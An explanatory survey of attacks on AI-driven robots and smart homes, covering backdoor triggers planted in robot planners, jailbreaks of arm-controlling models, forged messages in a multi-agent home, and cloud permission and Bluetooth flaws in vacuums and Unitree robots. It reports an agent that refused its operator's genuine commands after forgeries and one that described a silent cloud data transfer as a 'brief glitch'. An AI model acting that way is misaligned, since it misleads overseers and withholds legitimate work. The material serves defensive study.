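Text can also do harm by delaying a robot's decision, even if the decision itself doesn't change. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies words in a scene that make a robot's model reason for too long. A moving vehicle that correctly decides to brake may still crash if the decision comes two seconds late.

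### The robot that cut a toy hand

In *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, Koetsier (2026) reported that a single word had made a robot attack a model hand with a knife. The test came from a paper accepted at IROS 2026, a robotics conference. Koetsier wrote that the method had a near-100% success rate "across various robot models", but the paper supports a narrower claim.

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on robot planners that run on a shared language model. Each robot adds a small set of learned values that adapt the shared model to its job. The researchers poisoned the training data for those values so that a nonsense word in a request would trigger a harmful plan. The attack does not change the shared model, so inspecting that model would not reveal the trigger.

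The researchers tested two trigger words on each of seven language models, the oldest being GPT-2. The models produced the harmful steps for 97.3% to 100% of requests that contained a trigger. When a request had no trigger, they behaved normally at least 99.4% of the time. Their ordinary plans also worked about as well in a household simulator as those of clean models, so an owner would be unlikely to notice anything wrong.

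These percentages describe written plans. The physical test used an industrial arm on a wheeled base, with a toy knife, toy fruit and a toy hand. When a request to serve an apple included the trigger word, the resulting plan ended with cutting the hand, and the robot carried it out. Al Nahian and colleagues present this as a demonstration and give no success rate. Their claim that the threat "can be fatal" is reasonable for a strong robot with a real knife, but a test on a toy hand doesn't measure how likely a death would be.

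The attacker needs access to the training data or the training process, and later has to get the trigger word into a request. Other words can also set off the harmful plan by accident. This happened up to 71.6% of the time when the researchers gave a model ten hand-picked triggers, like those used in earlier attacks. Their own method of choosing triggers reduced this to 2.5%.

### Malicious users, and what a simulator can predict

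RoboPAIR (2024) showed that a malicious user could get a robot's language model to accept harmful requests by having a second model rewrite them until the first produced commands the robot could run. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, found that newer models often comply with little or no persuasion. Seven of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused 73% of dangerous requests in text but only 19% when they controlled a simulated arm by choosing gripper positions.

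The second study was not a replication of the first. Four of its five tasks sounded ordinary, such as putting a can on a burner when the can held compressed air, so some models may have complied because they missed the danger. Its comparison between a simulator and a real robot is more useful for judging the other experiments. Sun and colleagues built the same five scenes in both, and six models refused 19% of requests in the simulator and 18% of 612 trials on the real arm. When three models controlled the arm's joints directly, the refusal rates were further apart, at 31% and 41%.

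A careful simulation can therefore give a fair idea of which requests a model will comply with. This supports the kitchen study's finding that a planner may act on text it merely observes, though newer models may do so at different rates than GPT-4o-mini.

Simulators are much less reliable at showing the consequences of a robot's actions. In the kitchen study, the simulator let a robot slice an egg it had already broken, so sabotaged runs scored better than they could have in a real kitchen. It also did not model fire or injury, so the researchers had to infer the danger of a knife in a microwave.

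Staged demonstrations have the opposite weakness. They prove that a real machine can make the movement, but the people staging them choose the lighting, the position of the sign and which attempt to show. The sign and notice attacks also ran on research systems. A delivery robot whose bumper cuts power to its wheels on contact might follow the same sign without hurting anyone. Testing such a robot with its normal safety functions on would provide much better evidence about robots in use, and the test should measure injuries and damage as well as changed commands.

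### Checking a plan before it runs

One defence against printed text is to make robots ignore it. Iranmanesh and Liu describe two ways of making vision models less sensitive to written words, and both reduce errors without eliminating them. But ignoring all text would make robots less useful. Burbano and colleagues give the example of road workers who direct traffic with signs, which self-driving cars already struggle to follow. A robot could instead accept instructions only from people it can identify. That might work in a household, but a car can't know every road worker in advance.

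Burbano and colleagues conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its current situation. A more dependable way to do this is to leave the instruction aside and check the action that the model proposes. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes RoboGuard, which compares a planner's output with safety rules written in linear temporal logic. This logic adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logical statements. A rule against the knife attack could read:

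□ ¬(knife in microwave ∧ door closed)

The square means "at every step", so the rule forbids the knife from ever being inside the microwave while the door is closed. Software can convert such a rule into a small state machine and run the proposed plan through it. Picking up the knife, opening the microwave and putting the knife inside all pass. Closing the door breaks the rule, so the software rejects the plan before the robot moves.

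LLaMAR chooses one action at a time, so it has no complete plan to check in advance. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail that suits this case because it runs before each action. It checks the robot's recent actions and what the next one might cause, and can block that action or make the robot plan again. In the kitchen, it could stop the robot from closing the door on the knife.

Such rules work best for actions that are nearly always wrong. A rule that the robot may cut only food would have stopped the plan to cut the toy hand, whether a hidden trigger, a printed sign or the owner had caused it. A rule against breaking eggs has to depend on the task, because a complete ban would stop an attack but also stop the robot from making an omelette. No physical rule would have stopped the robot that delivered the wrong object, because fetching a bottle is as safe as fetching a cup unless the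 bottle contains something dangerous, such as bleach.

A check can also fail because it relies on wrong information. Huang and colleagues note that "move forward" is safe in an open space and disastrous at the edge of a cliff, so the software needs information about where the robot is. If that information comes from the same vision model that a sticker has fooled, the software will approve the wrong action. RoboGuard and RoboSafe both use an AI model as part of the guardrail, so designers should test whether a sign that misleads the planner also misleads the guardrail. A depth sensor that detects debris on a roof is a better source for a landing check because it measures shapes and isn't affected by printed text.

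A vision-language-action model may produce no readable plan, but the software can still limit speed and force, keep the arm out of certain areas, and stop it when a person comes too close. These limits could keep a punch from VicOne's dog slow, weak and away from the audience, but they would not prevent the dog from making the wrong gesture.

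## A home run by three agents: the Imperial College testbed

The attacks on Gemini and on robots worked by misleading a model. An attacker who can put messages on a home's broker may not need to mislead a model, because devices act on any valid message, whoever wrote it. In 2026 researchers at Imperial College London tested this and other weaknesses in a smart home run by three AI agents, one on a desktop computer, one on an Android phone and one on a small PC. The agents controlled real lights, switches and sensors through one MQTT broker and Home Assistant, an open-source program that gives devices from different makers a common set of controls.

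The testbed used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets an AI model operate a computer. The researchers examined what the machines and network around the agents would let through, and did not try to fool the models.

### Cloud, local and hybrid arrangements

In a cloud arrangement, the model runs on a provider's servers, so the agent has to send information about the home to those servers every time it makes a plan. The researchers measured about 65 KB sent per planning cycle, enough for roughly 10,000 words of plain text. In a local arrangement, the models run on machines in the home, and no data routinely leaves it. A hybrid arrangement uses both, typically with a cloud model taking over work that the local one can't handle.

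The researchers counted calls to a cloud model but did not run the same household tasks in each arrangement, so the 65 KB is better evidence of the direction of the difference than of its size. Local hardware also has a security drawback, because it is too weak to run a full set of AI guardrails alongside the agent. The researchers suggest quick local checks, with slower cloud checks for high-stakes actions, but the cloud checks would send some of the data back out of the home.

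### Four messages the broker should have refused

While the agents cooperated, every message on the broker named its sender correctly. The researchers then sent four kinds of bad message, and the broker accepted them all: one with no sender, one with a forged sender, an old command sent again, and a command published directly to a device's topic.

The sender's name was only text that the sender filled in. The phone reached the broker through an encrypted tunnel, which stops outsiders from reading or changing the traffic, but a machine inside the tunnel can still send messages under any name. An attacker must therefore control a machine that can reach the broker, but one is enough, so the lights and switches are only as secure as the weakest of the three computers.

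OpenClaw's security guidance partly explains the gap. It assumes a personal assistant with one trusted operator for each gateway, the program that connects agents to their tools and messages. If every agent belongs to the same trusted person, the agents seem to have little reason to prove their identity to each other. That assumption fails once an attacker takes over one agent's machine. The Imperial researchers write at one point that no open-source agent framework enforces cryptographic proof of who sent a message. Their evidence covers only the frameworks they used or examined, and elsewhere they limit the claim to those.

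The forged messages also had the unplanned effect of making the coordinating agent suspect everything on the broker, so it refused genuine commands from its operator. The researchers had to resolve this through Telegram, a separate messaging app. A conventional controller would have kept obeying any valid message, whether genuine or forged. With an agent, an attacker who wants a boiler to stay on might only need to send enough obvious forgeries that the agent ignores the real command to switch it off.

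### What a monitor can do in 117 milliseconds

In the local arrangement, an average of 116.7 ms passed between sending a command and confirming that the device had changed. The researchers consider this fast enough to intercept most physical actuators in real time, but the action they timed was switching a light. Whether it is fast enough for other devices depends on how fast they move.

A motorised door lock takes about 500 ms to move its bolt. If notice of a bad command reaches a monitor after 117 ms, the bolt still has about 383 ms to go. A command to stop it might take another 117 ms, which leaves about 266 ms for the monitor's check. Ordinary code can compare a command with a list of rules in that time, but a language model would often be too slow. The lock must also be able to stop or reverse partway for the stop command to work.

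A solid-state relay, which has no moving parts, switches current electronically in less than 5 ms. By the time the command reaches the monitor, the current has been flowing for more than 110 ms, so the monitor can only record the event and try to undo it. A quarter of a second of heat from a room heater does no harm, but if the relay starts a press with someone's hand inside, the monitor is too late to prevent the injury and its record can only help investigators.

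Even the lock example is optimistic about how much time the monitor has. The 117 ms ended when the system confirmed that the light had changed, but a lock can't confirm that it is open until its bolt has moved. So the monitor has 383 ms only if it reads the command in transit through the broker instead of waiting for the lock's report. An average also hides the slowest cases, which matter most to anyone relying on a monitor to intervene.

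Holding a risky command until a check approves it avoids this race, and few residents would notice a door unlocking a tenth of a second later.

### Thirty-six seconds out of contact

The researchers also switched off the phone's Wi-Fi, which forced the phone onto a USB connection. Its agent was out of contact for 35.7 seconds, about 300 times the usual delay before a command was confirmed. For 33.6 of those seconds, the network software was recovering. In separate tests, reconnecting to the broker took only 9.3 ms on average, so a faster broker would not have helped.

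During the gap, nobody could send the agent commands, monitor it or receive its logs. If it had unlocked a door just before losing the connection, the log entry would have arrived more than half a minute late. An attacker who can disrupt the Wi-Fi can choose when such a gap occurs.

The agent couldn't send commands through the broker during the gap either, which limits the danger. The remaining risks are commands sent just before the gap, devices that the phone can reach another way, such as over Bluetooth, and other machines using the absent agent's name. Home Assistant handles the commands sent before the gap, so a log kept there would record them without waiting for the phone.

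Most phones would switch to mobile data rather than a USB link, which is mainly a tool for developers. The researchers expect switching to mobile data to be quicker, so they treat 35.7 seconds as an upper bound, but that bound doesn't hold for a phone with no mobile signal. They recommend faster switching between networks and postponing safety-critical actions while the connection is unstable. A manufacturer could also have a heater switch off unless the agent renews its command every few minutes, which would limit the harm from a gap of any length.

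Agents can also lose track of each other while they are connected. The three agents messaged each other full task descriptions, and their copies began to differ within minutes. One agent took part in an experiment over the broker while its Telegram session had no record of the experiment. The researchers later added an agent that only keeps a shared, versioned record of tasks and device changes. It issues no commands and holds no device credentials, so an attacker who took it over could falsify the record but could not use the agent to control devices directly.

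### How data left the home unnoticed

To test whether a local setup would stay local, the researchers sent the phone's agent 109 KB of sensor data, more than its model could process. The framework passed the request to a cloud model run by Anthropic. The messages on the broker looked the same as before, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch". The researchers found out where the data had gone by monitoring network traffic, which few residents do.

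An attacker who can overload the local model can therefore cause household data to be sent outside the home. The data goes to the owner's chosen backup provider, so the attacker doesn't receive it. The leak is still a serious failure for someone who chose local models to keep the data at home.

The owner can prevent this by leaving the list of backup models empty, according to *Model failover*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation. The framework now announces a switch in private chats but not in group chats. The documentation also says that input too long for a model should not trigger a switch, but that error 499 can, because it counts as a timeout. The phone's model returned error 499, which may be why an overload triggered a switch despite the rule.

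With an empty list, the agent will sometimes fail to answer. That is acceptable if the boiler has its own thermostat and the door still opens with a key. If the home can't function without the agent, the owner will be tempted to turn the backup on again.

### Signatures, single-use numbers and permissions

The Imperial researchers recommend three remedies for the bad messages, all long established in other networked systems, but did not build or test them in the home.

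The first is to have every agent sign its messages with its own key. One common method, HMAC, puts the message and a secret key through a fixed calculation that produces a short code:

code = HMAC(key, sender + topic + command + number + expiry time)

The sender attaches the code to the message, and the broker repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If anyone has changed the message or used a different key, the codes won't match and the broker drops the message. Each agent needs a separate key, because a compromised phone could use a shared key to sign messages as the desktop computer.

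A signature alone does not stop a replay, since a recorded "unlock" command still has a valid signature. The second remedy is to put a number in each message that the broker accepts only once. The simplest version is a counter, where the broker rejects any number that isn't higher than the last one from that sender. The broker has to keep the last number through a restart, or old commands become valid again. The message also needs an expiry time, because an attacker could block a command and deliver it for the first time an hour later. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, tested single-use keys for starting a session, and their system rejected every replay within milliseconds.

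The third remedy is a list of the topics each agent may use. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter version for agents' tool calls. A permission table limits which tools an agent may call and which values it may pass to them, and the agent cannot extend the table while it runs. In a home, such a table could let the phone's agent switch the bedroom light and set the heating between 16 and 22 °C, but prevent it from sending anything to the front door.

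| Message the broker accepted | Remedy that would stop it |
|---|---|
| No sender | Signature |
| Forged sender | Signature with a separate key for each agent |
| Old command sent again | Single-use number |
| Direct command to a device | Topic permissions, even if the sender has a valid key |

Signatures would also help with the agent that stopped trusting its operator. If software drops forged messages before the model reads them, those messages can't lead the model to distrust the rest.

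### When the agent that signs has been fooled

None of this helps if an agent follows a planted instruction, like the one in the calendar invitation sent to Gemini, because the agent signs the harmful command with its own key, gives it a fresh number and sends it to a topic it is allowed to use. The signature at least shows investigators which agent sent the command.

Sambrook and Sovio tested this problem with agents that sign documents. They kept the signing keys in secure hardware, so the agents could use them but never read or leak them. Without further checks, misled agents still got the hardware to sign the wrong documents in some trials, because the hardware protected the keys but could not check whether the operator wanted the signature.

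In their remedy, the operator registered a digital fingerprint of the right document before the agent read any outside material. The system then refused to sign anything else, whatever the agent had read. If nobody could name the document in advance, the system asked a person. A second language model also judged the requests, but it approved the wrong document every time the attacker gave that document a plausible name.

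A household could use the same method for a fixed plan, such as running the boiler from six to seven each morning, and software could hold the agent to exactly that plan. This doesn't work for a request like "keep the house comfortable", because the resident hasn't said which commands it should involve. Such a request still needs the same limits and confirmations that Gemini needed.

*Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a survey, names authentication and cryptographic proof of origin as primary defences against both impersonation and poisoned context. They are well suited to stopping impersonation, but against poisoned context they only work on channels that carry signatures. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) makes this point about an agent's memory, where signing records did not stop false instructions that arrived as tool output. Likewise, signing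 every message on a home's broker would leave emails, web pages and calendar entries unchecked.

### Does architecture matter more than the model?

The Imperial researchers conclude that the way people deploy agents determines security more than any defence in the model or its prompts. Their argument is sound for privacy, because a cloud agent has to send data to the cloud however good its training and guardrails are.

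The study does not show this for unauthorised actions. It excluded attacks on the models and did not compare stronger and weaker models or guardrails, so it does not measure how much stronger ones would help. The broker's failure also has little to do with whether the agents run locally, because cloud agents using the same broker with the same settings would have had the same problem.

Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) varied both the model and the software around it, though not in homes. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, they ran 406 attack tasks on five models and three agent platforms. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on ordinary OpenClaw and on SeClaw, a version with added defences and fewer features.

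| Model | OpenClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.9% |

With GPT-5.4, moving from OpenClaw to SeClaw cut the rate from 69.7% to 21.9%. Staying on OpenClaw and switching the model to Claude Opus 4.6 cut it by the same amount, and making both changes lowered it by only one more percentage point. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, SeClaw made almost no difference overall, and instructions planted in documents succeeded more often than on OpenClaw.

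Smaller comparisons also found that the model and the framework both had large effects. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), OpenClaw's baseline defence rate ranged from 17% to 83% depending on the model. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) kept the model the same and changed the framework. Attempts to spread to other machines succeeded 8.3% of the time on OpenClaw and 66.7% on KimiClaw, a related service.

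The choice of model can only affect attacks that go through the model. Niu and colleagues found that malicious plug-ins succeeded every time on the two platforms that allowed them, whichever model was in use, because their code bypassed the model. The plug-ins never succeeded on SeClaw, which doesn't load them. The forged messages in the Imperial home are similar, since a command published directly to a light never reaches a model that could refuse it. A planted instruction does reach the model, so some models might refuse it where others would not.

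## Robot vacuums that answered to strangers: DJI Romo and Shark

To send forged messages in the Imperial College home, an attacker had to control a machine that could reach the home's broker. A manufacturer's cloud broker connects every customer's devices, so a mistake in its permissions can expose many homes to a remote attacker. This happened twice in 2026, with robot vacuums from DJI, a Chinese company best known for drones, and SharkNinja, which owns the Shark brand. In both cases, the cloud service checked who was connecting but not which machines they were allowed to control.

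### A game controller and 6,700 vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to work out how DJI's app communicated with its servers. He then copied his own vacuum's token. When his program used it to connect, thousands of other vacuums replied as well.

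The token was genuine, so DJI's broker correctly accepted Azdoufal's connection. But as DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, explains, the broker had no rules limiting which topics each customer could read. DJI pointed out that it had always encrypted the connection. That was true, but encryption didn't protect other people's messages, because Azdoufal had connected as a customer and the server delivered those messages to him in readable form.

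Azdoufal demonstrated this on 10 February to a reporter from The Verge, whose article Digitpatrox reposted as *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. In nine minutes, his laptop listed 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 messages. The reporter gave him the serial number of a Romo in a colleague's home. Azdoufal could see that the robot was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and he obtained an accurate floor plan of the home while in another country.

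News reports give different totals for the same demonstration. The 6,700 devices were vacuums, and "about 7,000" is that number rounded up. Sims reports in *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices* that the total passes 10,000 if it includes several thousand DJI portable power stations that used the same servers. All of these figures undercount the exposed devices, because a vacuum that was offline during those nine minutes would not have appeared.

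The demonstration is better evidence that Azdoufal could read strangers' data than that he could command their vacuums. He said he had been able to drive other Romos and watch through their cameras, and had tested this with a friend. By 10 February DJI had closed that access, so he could not move the colleague's vacuum or see through its camera. DJI later admitted a "theoretical potential" for strangers to watch live video.

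### What DJI fixed, and when

DJI says it found the flaw itself in late January, which Azdoufal doubts. It released a first patch on 8 February but didn't apply it to all its servers. Two days later it told The Verge that it had resolved the issue, about half an hour before thousands of robots appeared on Azdoufal's map. A second patch that day covered the remaining servers, and by the next morning his program could not reach any vacuum, including his own. DJI applied both patches itself, so owners had nothing to install.

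At least two other flaws remained after those patches. One let Azdoufal watch his own Romo's video without entering its PIN, and DJI fixed it by late February, according to VnExpress' *Được thưởng 30.000 USD sau khi tạo 'đội quân' 7.000 robot*. The Verge considered the other too serious to describe before it was fixed. DJI says in its blog post *Security and Continuous Improvement* that its updates "fully resolve the issue". At about the same time, it told journalists that some fixes could take up to another month, according to 24tv.ua's *DJI заплатит 30 тысяч долларов мужчине, который случайно хакнул 7000 роботов-пылесосов*. The statements can both be true because the post covers only the permission flaw, but an owner who read only the post would have thought the work was finished.

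DJI also gave two differing accounts of possible misuse. It told The Verge that nearly all the suspicious activity came from researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". The blog post leaves out the exceptions and says DJI found no evidence of misuse. DJI agreed to pay Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his discoveries but did not say which, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026).

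The blog post lists three security certifications for the Romo, but these did not guarantee that one customer's token would fail on another customer's vacuum. A tester can check this by trying one vacuum's token on a second vacuum.

### One certificate for a whole region

The Shark flaw went further because it gave an attacker root access to the vacuums. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 opened his own Shark vacuum and copied its certificate, which proves the device's identity to SharkNinja's cloud service on Amazon Web Services (AWS). The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) explains that the service's message broker let anyone with that certificate send messages to any Shark device in the same AWS region, a geographical group of Amazon's data centres.

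Many Shark vacuums also had a feature that ran commands from the cloud with full privileges. tokay0 bought a second vacuum of a different model and used the first one's certificate to take control of it, drive it around and watch through its camera. The vacuums he tested also stored a map of the home and an unencrypted Wi-Fi password. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) notes that the password could give an attacker a way into the rest of the home network.

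The second vacuum's own certificate could not be used to reach other machines. That didn't protect the vacuum, because the broker applied the permissions of the sender's certificate. A customer with a correctly configured vacuum could therefore still be exposed by a badly configured one in a stranger's house.

Reports disagree about how the mistake arose. The Hacker News says the correctly limited vacuum had firmware several years newer, which suggests that SharkNinja corrected new certificates but didn't update old ones. CyberInsider says that vacuum's firmware was older, which would mean the company introduced the mistake later. In either case, SharkNinja had already written a suitable rule for at least one model.

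tokay0 monitored one AWS region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers. Of those devices, 673,816, or 44%, sent a reply linked to the command feature. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* describes these as replies to a "command probe", which could suggest that he sent something to every machine. According to The Hacker News, he observed the replies in the traffic and tried the attack only on vacuums he had bought. So the figure estimates how many machines an attacker could have commanded, and nobody is known to have hacked them. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) found no public evidence of attacks on customers.

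He could not tell how many certificates had the faulty permissions, but an attacker needed only one in each region.

### From the report in March to the fix in July

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | tokay0 contacts SharkNinja |
| 11 March | He sends the details, which the company acknowledges the next day |
| 27 April | SharkNinja says it is reviewing the report |
| 11 June | He requests a CVE number, a public identifier for a security flaw |
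| 3 July | SharkNinja promises to confirm a completion date by 10 July, but no email arrives |
| 13 July | He publishes his findings without the attack scripts |
| 20 July | SharkNinja patches the flaw |
| 21 July | Tom's Hardware reports the company's statement that it has "completely addressed" the flaw |

The account of the correspondence is tokay0's, and he also recorded the patch date, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. The fix came 141 days after his first message and seven days after he published. Publicity probably sped up the fix, although SharkNinja may already have been close to finishing it.

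It is hard to see why the repair took so long. According to Amazon's guidance, a company can replace an overly broad permission rule with a narrower version, which then applies to every certificate that uses the rule. SharkNinja needed to make sure the new version did not break normal functions, but it did not need to update the firmware on a million vacuums. Amazon also offers an auditing tool that flags this kind of rule as critical, but it is not publicly known whether SharkNinja used it.

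Until the fix, owners could protect themselves only by disconnecting the vacuum from Wi-Fi, which meant losing app control, schedules and maps. A stronger password would not have helped, because the attack didn't use the owner's account.

### What a correct permission rule looks like

Both cases broke the principle of least privilege, which is to give each user, program or device only the access it needs. For cloud-connected devices, this requires per-device authorisation, so that a valid credential works only on the devices it was issued for.

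Suppose a broker has one topic for each vacuum's commands and another for its status reports. An over-broad rule might read:

Any vacuum may read and write: vacuums/\*/commands and vacuums/\*/status

The asterisk stands for any serial number, so the rule covers every vacuum the broker serves. A correct rule would read:

Each vacuum may read: vacuums/{its own serial number}/commands

Each vacuum may write: vacuums/{its own serial number}/status

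The broker fills in the serial number from the certificate used to connect, never from the message, because an attacker could forge the message, as in the Imperial home. AWS provides a placeholder for this.

The correct rule also limits what a vacuum may do with its own topics. A vacuum needs permission to receive commands but not to send them. The owner's app needs permission to send commands but not to receive them, and only for vacuums linked to that owner's account. Edwin Shuttleworth, a penetration tester at the security company Finite State, recommends checking that every device has a unique identity and that each identity can reach only its own resources and the operations it needs. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, quotes him calling the Shark flaw "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

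The table compares how many machines one stolen credential would reach.

| Permission rule | DJI Romo | Shark |
|---|---|---|
| The credential's own vacuum | 1 | 1 |
| Any device on the broker | At least 6,700 vacuums, or over 10,000 devices including power stations | Probably at least 673,816 vacuums in one region |

The DJI figures count devices whose data Azdoufal could read, while the Shark figure counts vacuums that appeared to have the command feature. In both cases, the overly broad rule let one credential reach thousands of devices.

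The correct rule also makes a large attack take far more work. An attacker would need 1,000 credentials to reach 1,000 homes, and copying one from a Shark vacuum meant taking the machine apart. Keeping keys in protected hardware makes each theft harder, but it doesn't correct a bad rule. Azdoufal reached other people's vacuums with his own token.

Shuttleworth describes the Shark attack as a chain of weaknesses, from poor protection of the vacuum's start-up process to the permission rule and the command feature. Removing the command feature would have prevented root access, but a stranger could still have read the traffic. Correcting the permission rule fixed both problems and protected old and new vacuums at once.

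### An agent with too much access

An agent that holds an over-broad credential can command a stranger's machine by mistake. Suppose a resident asks an agent to start the vacuum, and the agent gets one digit of the serial number wrong. If the wrong number belongs to another customer, that customer's vacuum starts. A broker that limited the credential to the resident's own devices would reject the command, and the agent would have to look up the number again.

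A broader request could do more damage. If the resident says "send all the vacuums back to their docks", the agent may query the broker for every vacuum it can reach. Because its credential works on all of them, it could reasonably assume they belong to the resident. It might then stop thousands of vacuums in other people's homes, even without a planted instruction or the model misbehaving.

Azdoufal's program came close to this situation, since he was looking for one vacuum and got thousands. He was watching the screen and realised something was wrong, but an agent running unattended might not.

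The confirmations that would have helped against the Gemini attack offer less protection here. The prompt "Start the vacuum?" appears on the phone of the resident who owns the agent and has no reason to refuse, while the person whose vacuum is about to move never sees it. Software around the agent can keep a list of the resident's own devices and reject commands to any others, which would catch honest mistakes. An attacker would use different software, so the manufacturer's broker still has to block commands to other people's devices.

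A vacuum is small and slow, so the main danger from these two flaws was to privacy. Even so, hackers who took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in 2024 used them to chase pets and shout racist abuse, according to Digitpatrox. The same mistake on a broker for heaters or door locks would be much worse. Tom's Hardware reports growing interest in vacuums that work entirely offline. These don't rely on the maker's broker, but owners can't start them while away from home.

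### How much the coding assistant mattered

*One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) argues that AI coding tools make it much easier for people with less technical knowledge to find and exploit software flaws. The Romo case partly supports this. Azdoufal says he isn't a security professional, and Claude Code helped him with the tedious work of decoding an interface that DJI built for its own app. More owners can now attempt such projects, so more will discover what a manufacturer's server lets them do.

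Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* calls the failure "almost comically basic", and it became obvious as soon as other people's vacuums replied, so the case does not show that Claude Code found a hard-to-find flaw. Azdoufal also works with AI for a living, so he is not a typical vacuum owner. Nobody tested how long the job would have taken him without Claude Code, or whether he would have given up.

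People found similar failures long before coding assistants existed. In 2017, according to DroneXL, the security researcher Kevin Finisterre discovered that DJI developers had left private keys in public code, which gave him access to customers' flight logs and passport scans. The Shark flaw required someone to open a vacuum and get into its electronics, which a coding assistant can't do.

There is stronger evidence from elsewhere that AI models can find less obvious flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports a test by Anthropic in which Claude models looked for logic bugs, mistakes that make software do the wrong thing without crashing. Given a body of code and no hints, Claude found 11 of 21 known bugs. An over-broad permission is a similar mistake, since everything seems to work. But Anthropic was testing its own models, and they could read the code. Someone studying a vacuum from outside usually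 can't read the maker's permission rules and has to infer them from the server's replies.

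## Bluetooth takeovers of Unitree robots

The vacuum flaws mainly threatened privacy, but a heavy walking robot can also injure people. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) calculates that a 50 kg robot moving at 3 metres per second has about 225 joules of kinetic energy, as much as a 15 kg weight dropped from 1.5 metres. Unitree, a Chinese company known for affordable robots, makes the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. Between September 2025 and August 2026, researchers published three sets of flaws that gave them root access to some of these robots. Two of the attacks started over Bluetooth, so the attacker only had to be near the robot.

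### One key for every robot

During set-up, the owner's phone sends a Unitree robot the name and password of a Wi-Fi network over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes how Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre used this feature to take over the robots. They named the exploit UniPwn and published it on 20 September 2025.

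The robots all encrypted their set-up messages with the same key, so a key taken from one robot worked on the rest. The login check only tested whether the sender could encrypt a fixed word with that key. The robot then passed the Wi-Fi name and password, unfiltered, to a script that ran with root access. An attacker could send commands in place of the Wi-Fi name, and the robot would run them.

Each mistake would have done less harm without the others. If every robot had its own key, an attacker would have needed the target robot's key. If the script had filtered its input, an intruder could have moved the robot to another Wi-Fi network but not run commands on the robot. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from the hacker group AHA!, points out that a proper login check would have kept strangers out but still let any legitimate user gain root access.

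AHA! estimated the severity of the unfiltered input at 7.3 out of 10, which is too low for the attack as a whole. The estimate assumes the attacker has to log in, a requirement AHA! calls "somewhat misleading" because the login was easy to pass. It also assumes no loss of availability, although Makris's proof of concept rebooted the robot. Changing both assumptions raises the score to 8.8.

The attack worked on four models because they share much of their software. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, traces all Unitree firmware to one code base. It lists the G1 and H1 as vulnerable up to version 1.4.4, and the Go2 and B2 up to 1.1.8. Sabouri contrasts this with Boston Dynamics' Spot, a robot dog for which each unit has its own key.

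Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, nevertheless call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison table lists it as having no secrets written into its software, which contradicts their finding about the shared key. If their overall judgement is right, it mainly shows how weak security is in the rest of the industry.

### Two other routes into the Go2

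*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two more ways to get root access to a Go2. Laflamme and a fellow researcher named Ruikai found them with the help of the older UniPwn flaw, which they used to get into the robot's software and study it.

The Go2 can run small programs that its owner writes. On firmware 1.1.7, it accepted these programs without a login through DDS, the system its components use to exchange messages, and ran them as root. An attacker could also get code onto the robot by changing one of the ready-made actions that the phone app stored in a database on the phone. In both demonstrations, the code ran when someone pressed a button on the robot's controller, so an owner could trigger it long after the attacker had left.

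When Laflamme reported the message flaw, Unitree asked him to test it on newer firmware, version 1.1.11. The attack failed because that version hid the messages it relied on. But the vulnerable code remained, and the researchers reached it through the app the same day.

Unitree released version 1.1.13 in February 2026 to close the app route. Laflamme expects the message route to stay open in the EDU edition because of the features that edition has to offer its users. Developers who want an AI agent to control a robot need some way to send it commands from other software, but this feature should require a login rather than be open to everyone on the network.

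### How UniBLEed got a robot's key from the cloud

In August 2026 Laflamme published UniBLEed, which covers two ways to get root access to the G1 EDU. He reproduced the flaws on four robots with firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, according to Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026).

One attack on the G1 worked over the robot's network. Owners can upload files for the robot's chatbot to draw on, but the upload service didn't properly check where it saved them. An attacker could therefore put a program in a folder from which another service would run it as root. The attack didn't use prompt injection, so a better language model in the chatbot wouldn't have prevented it.

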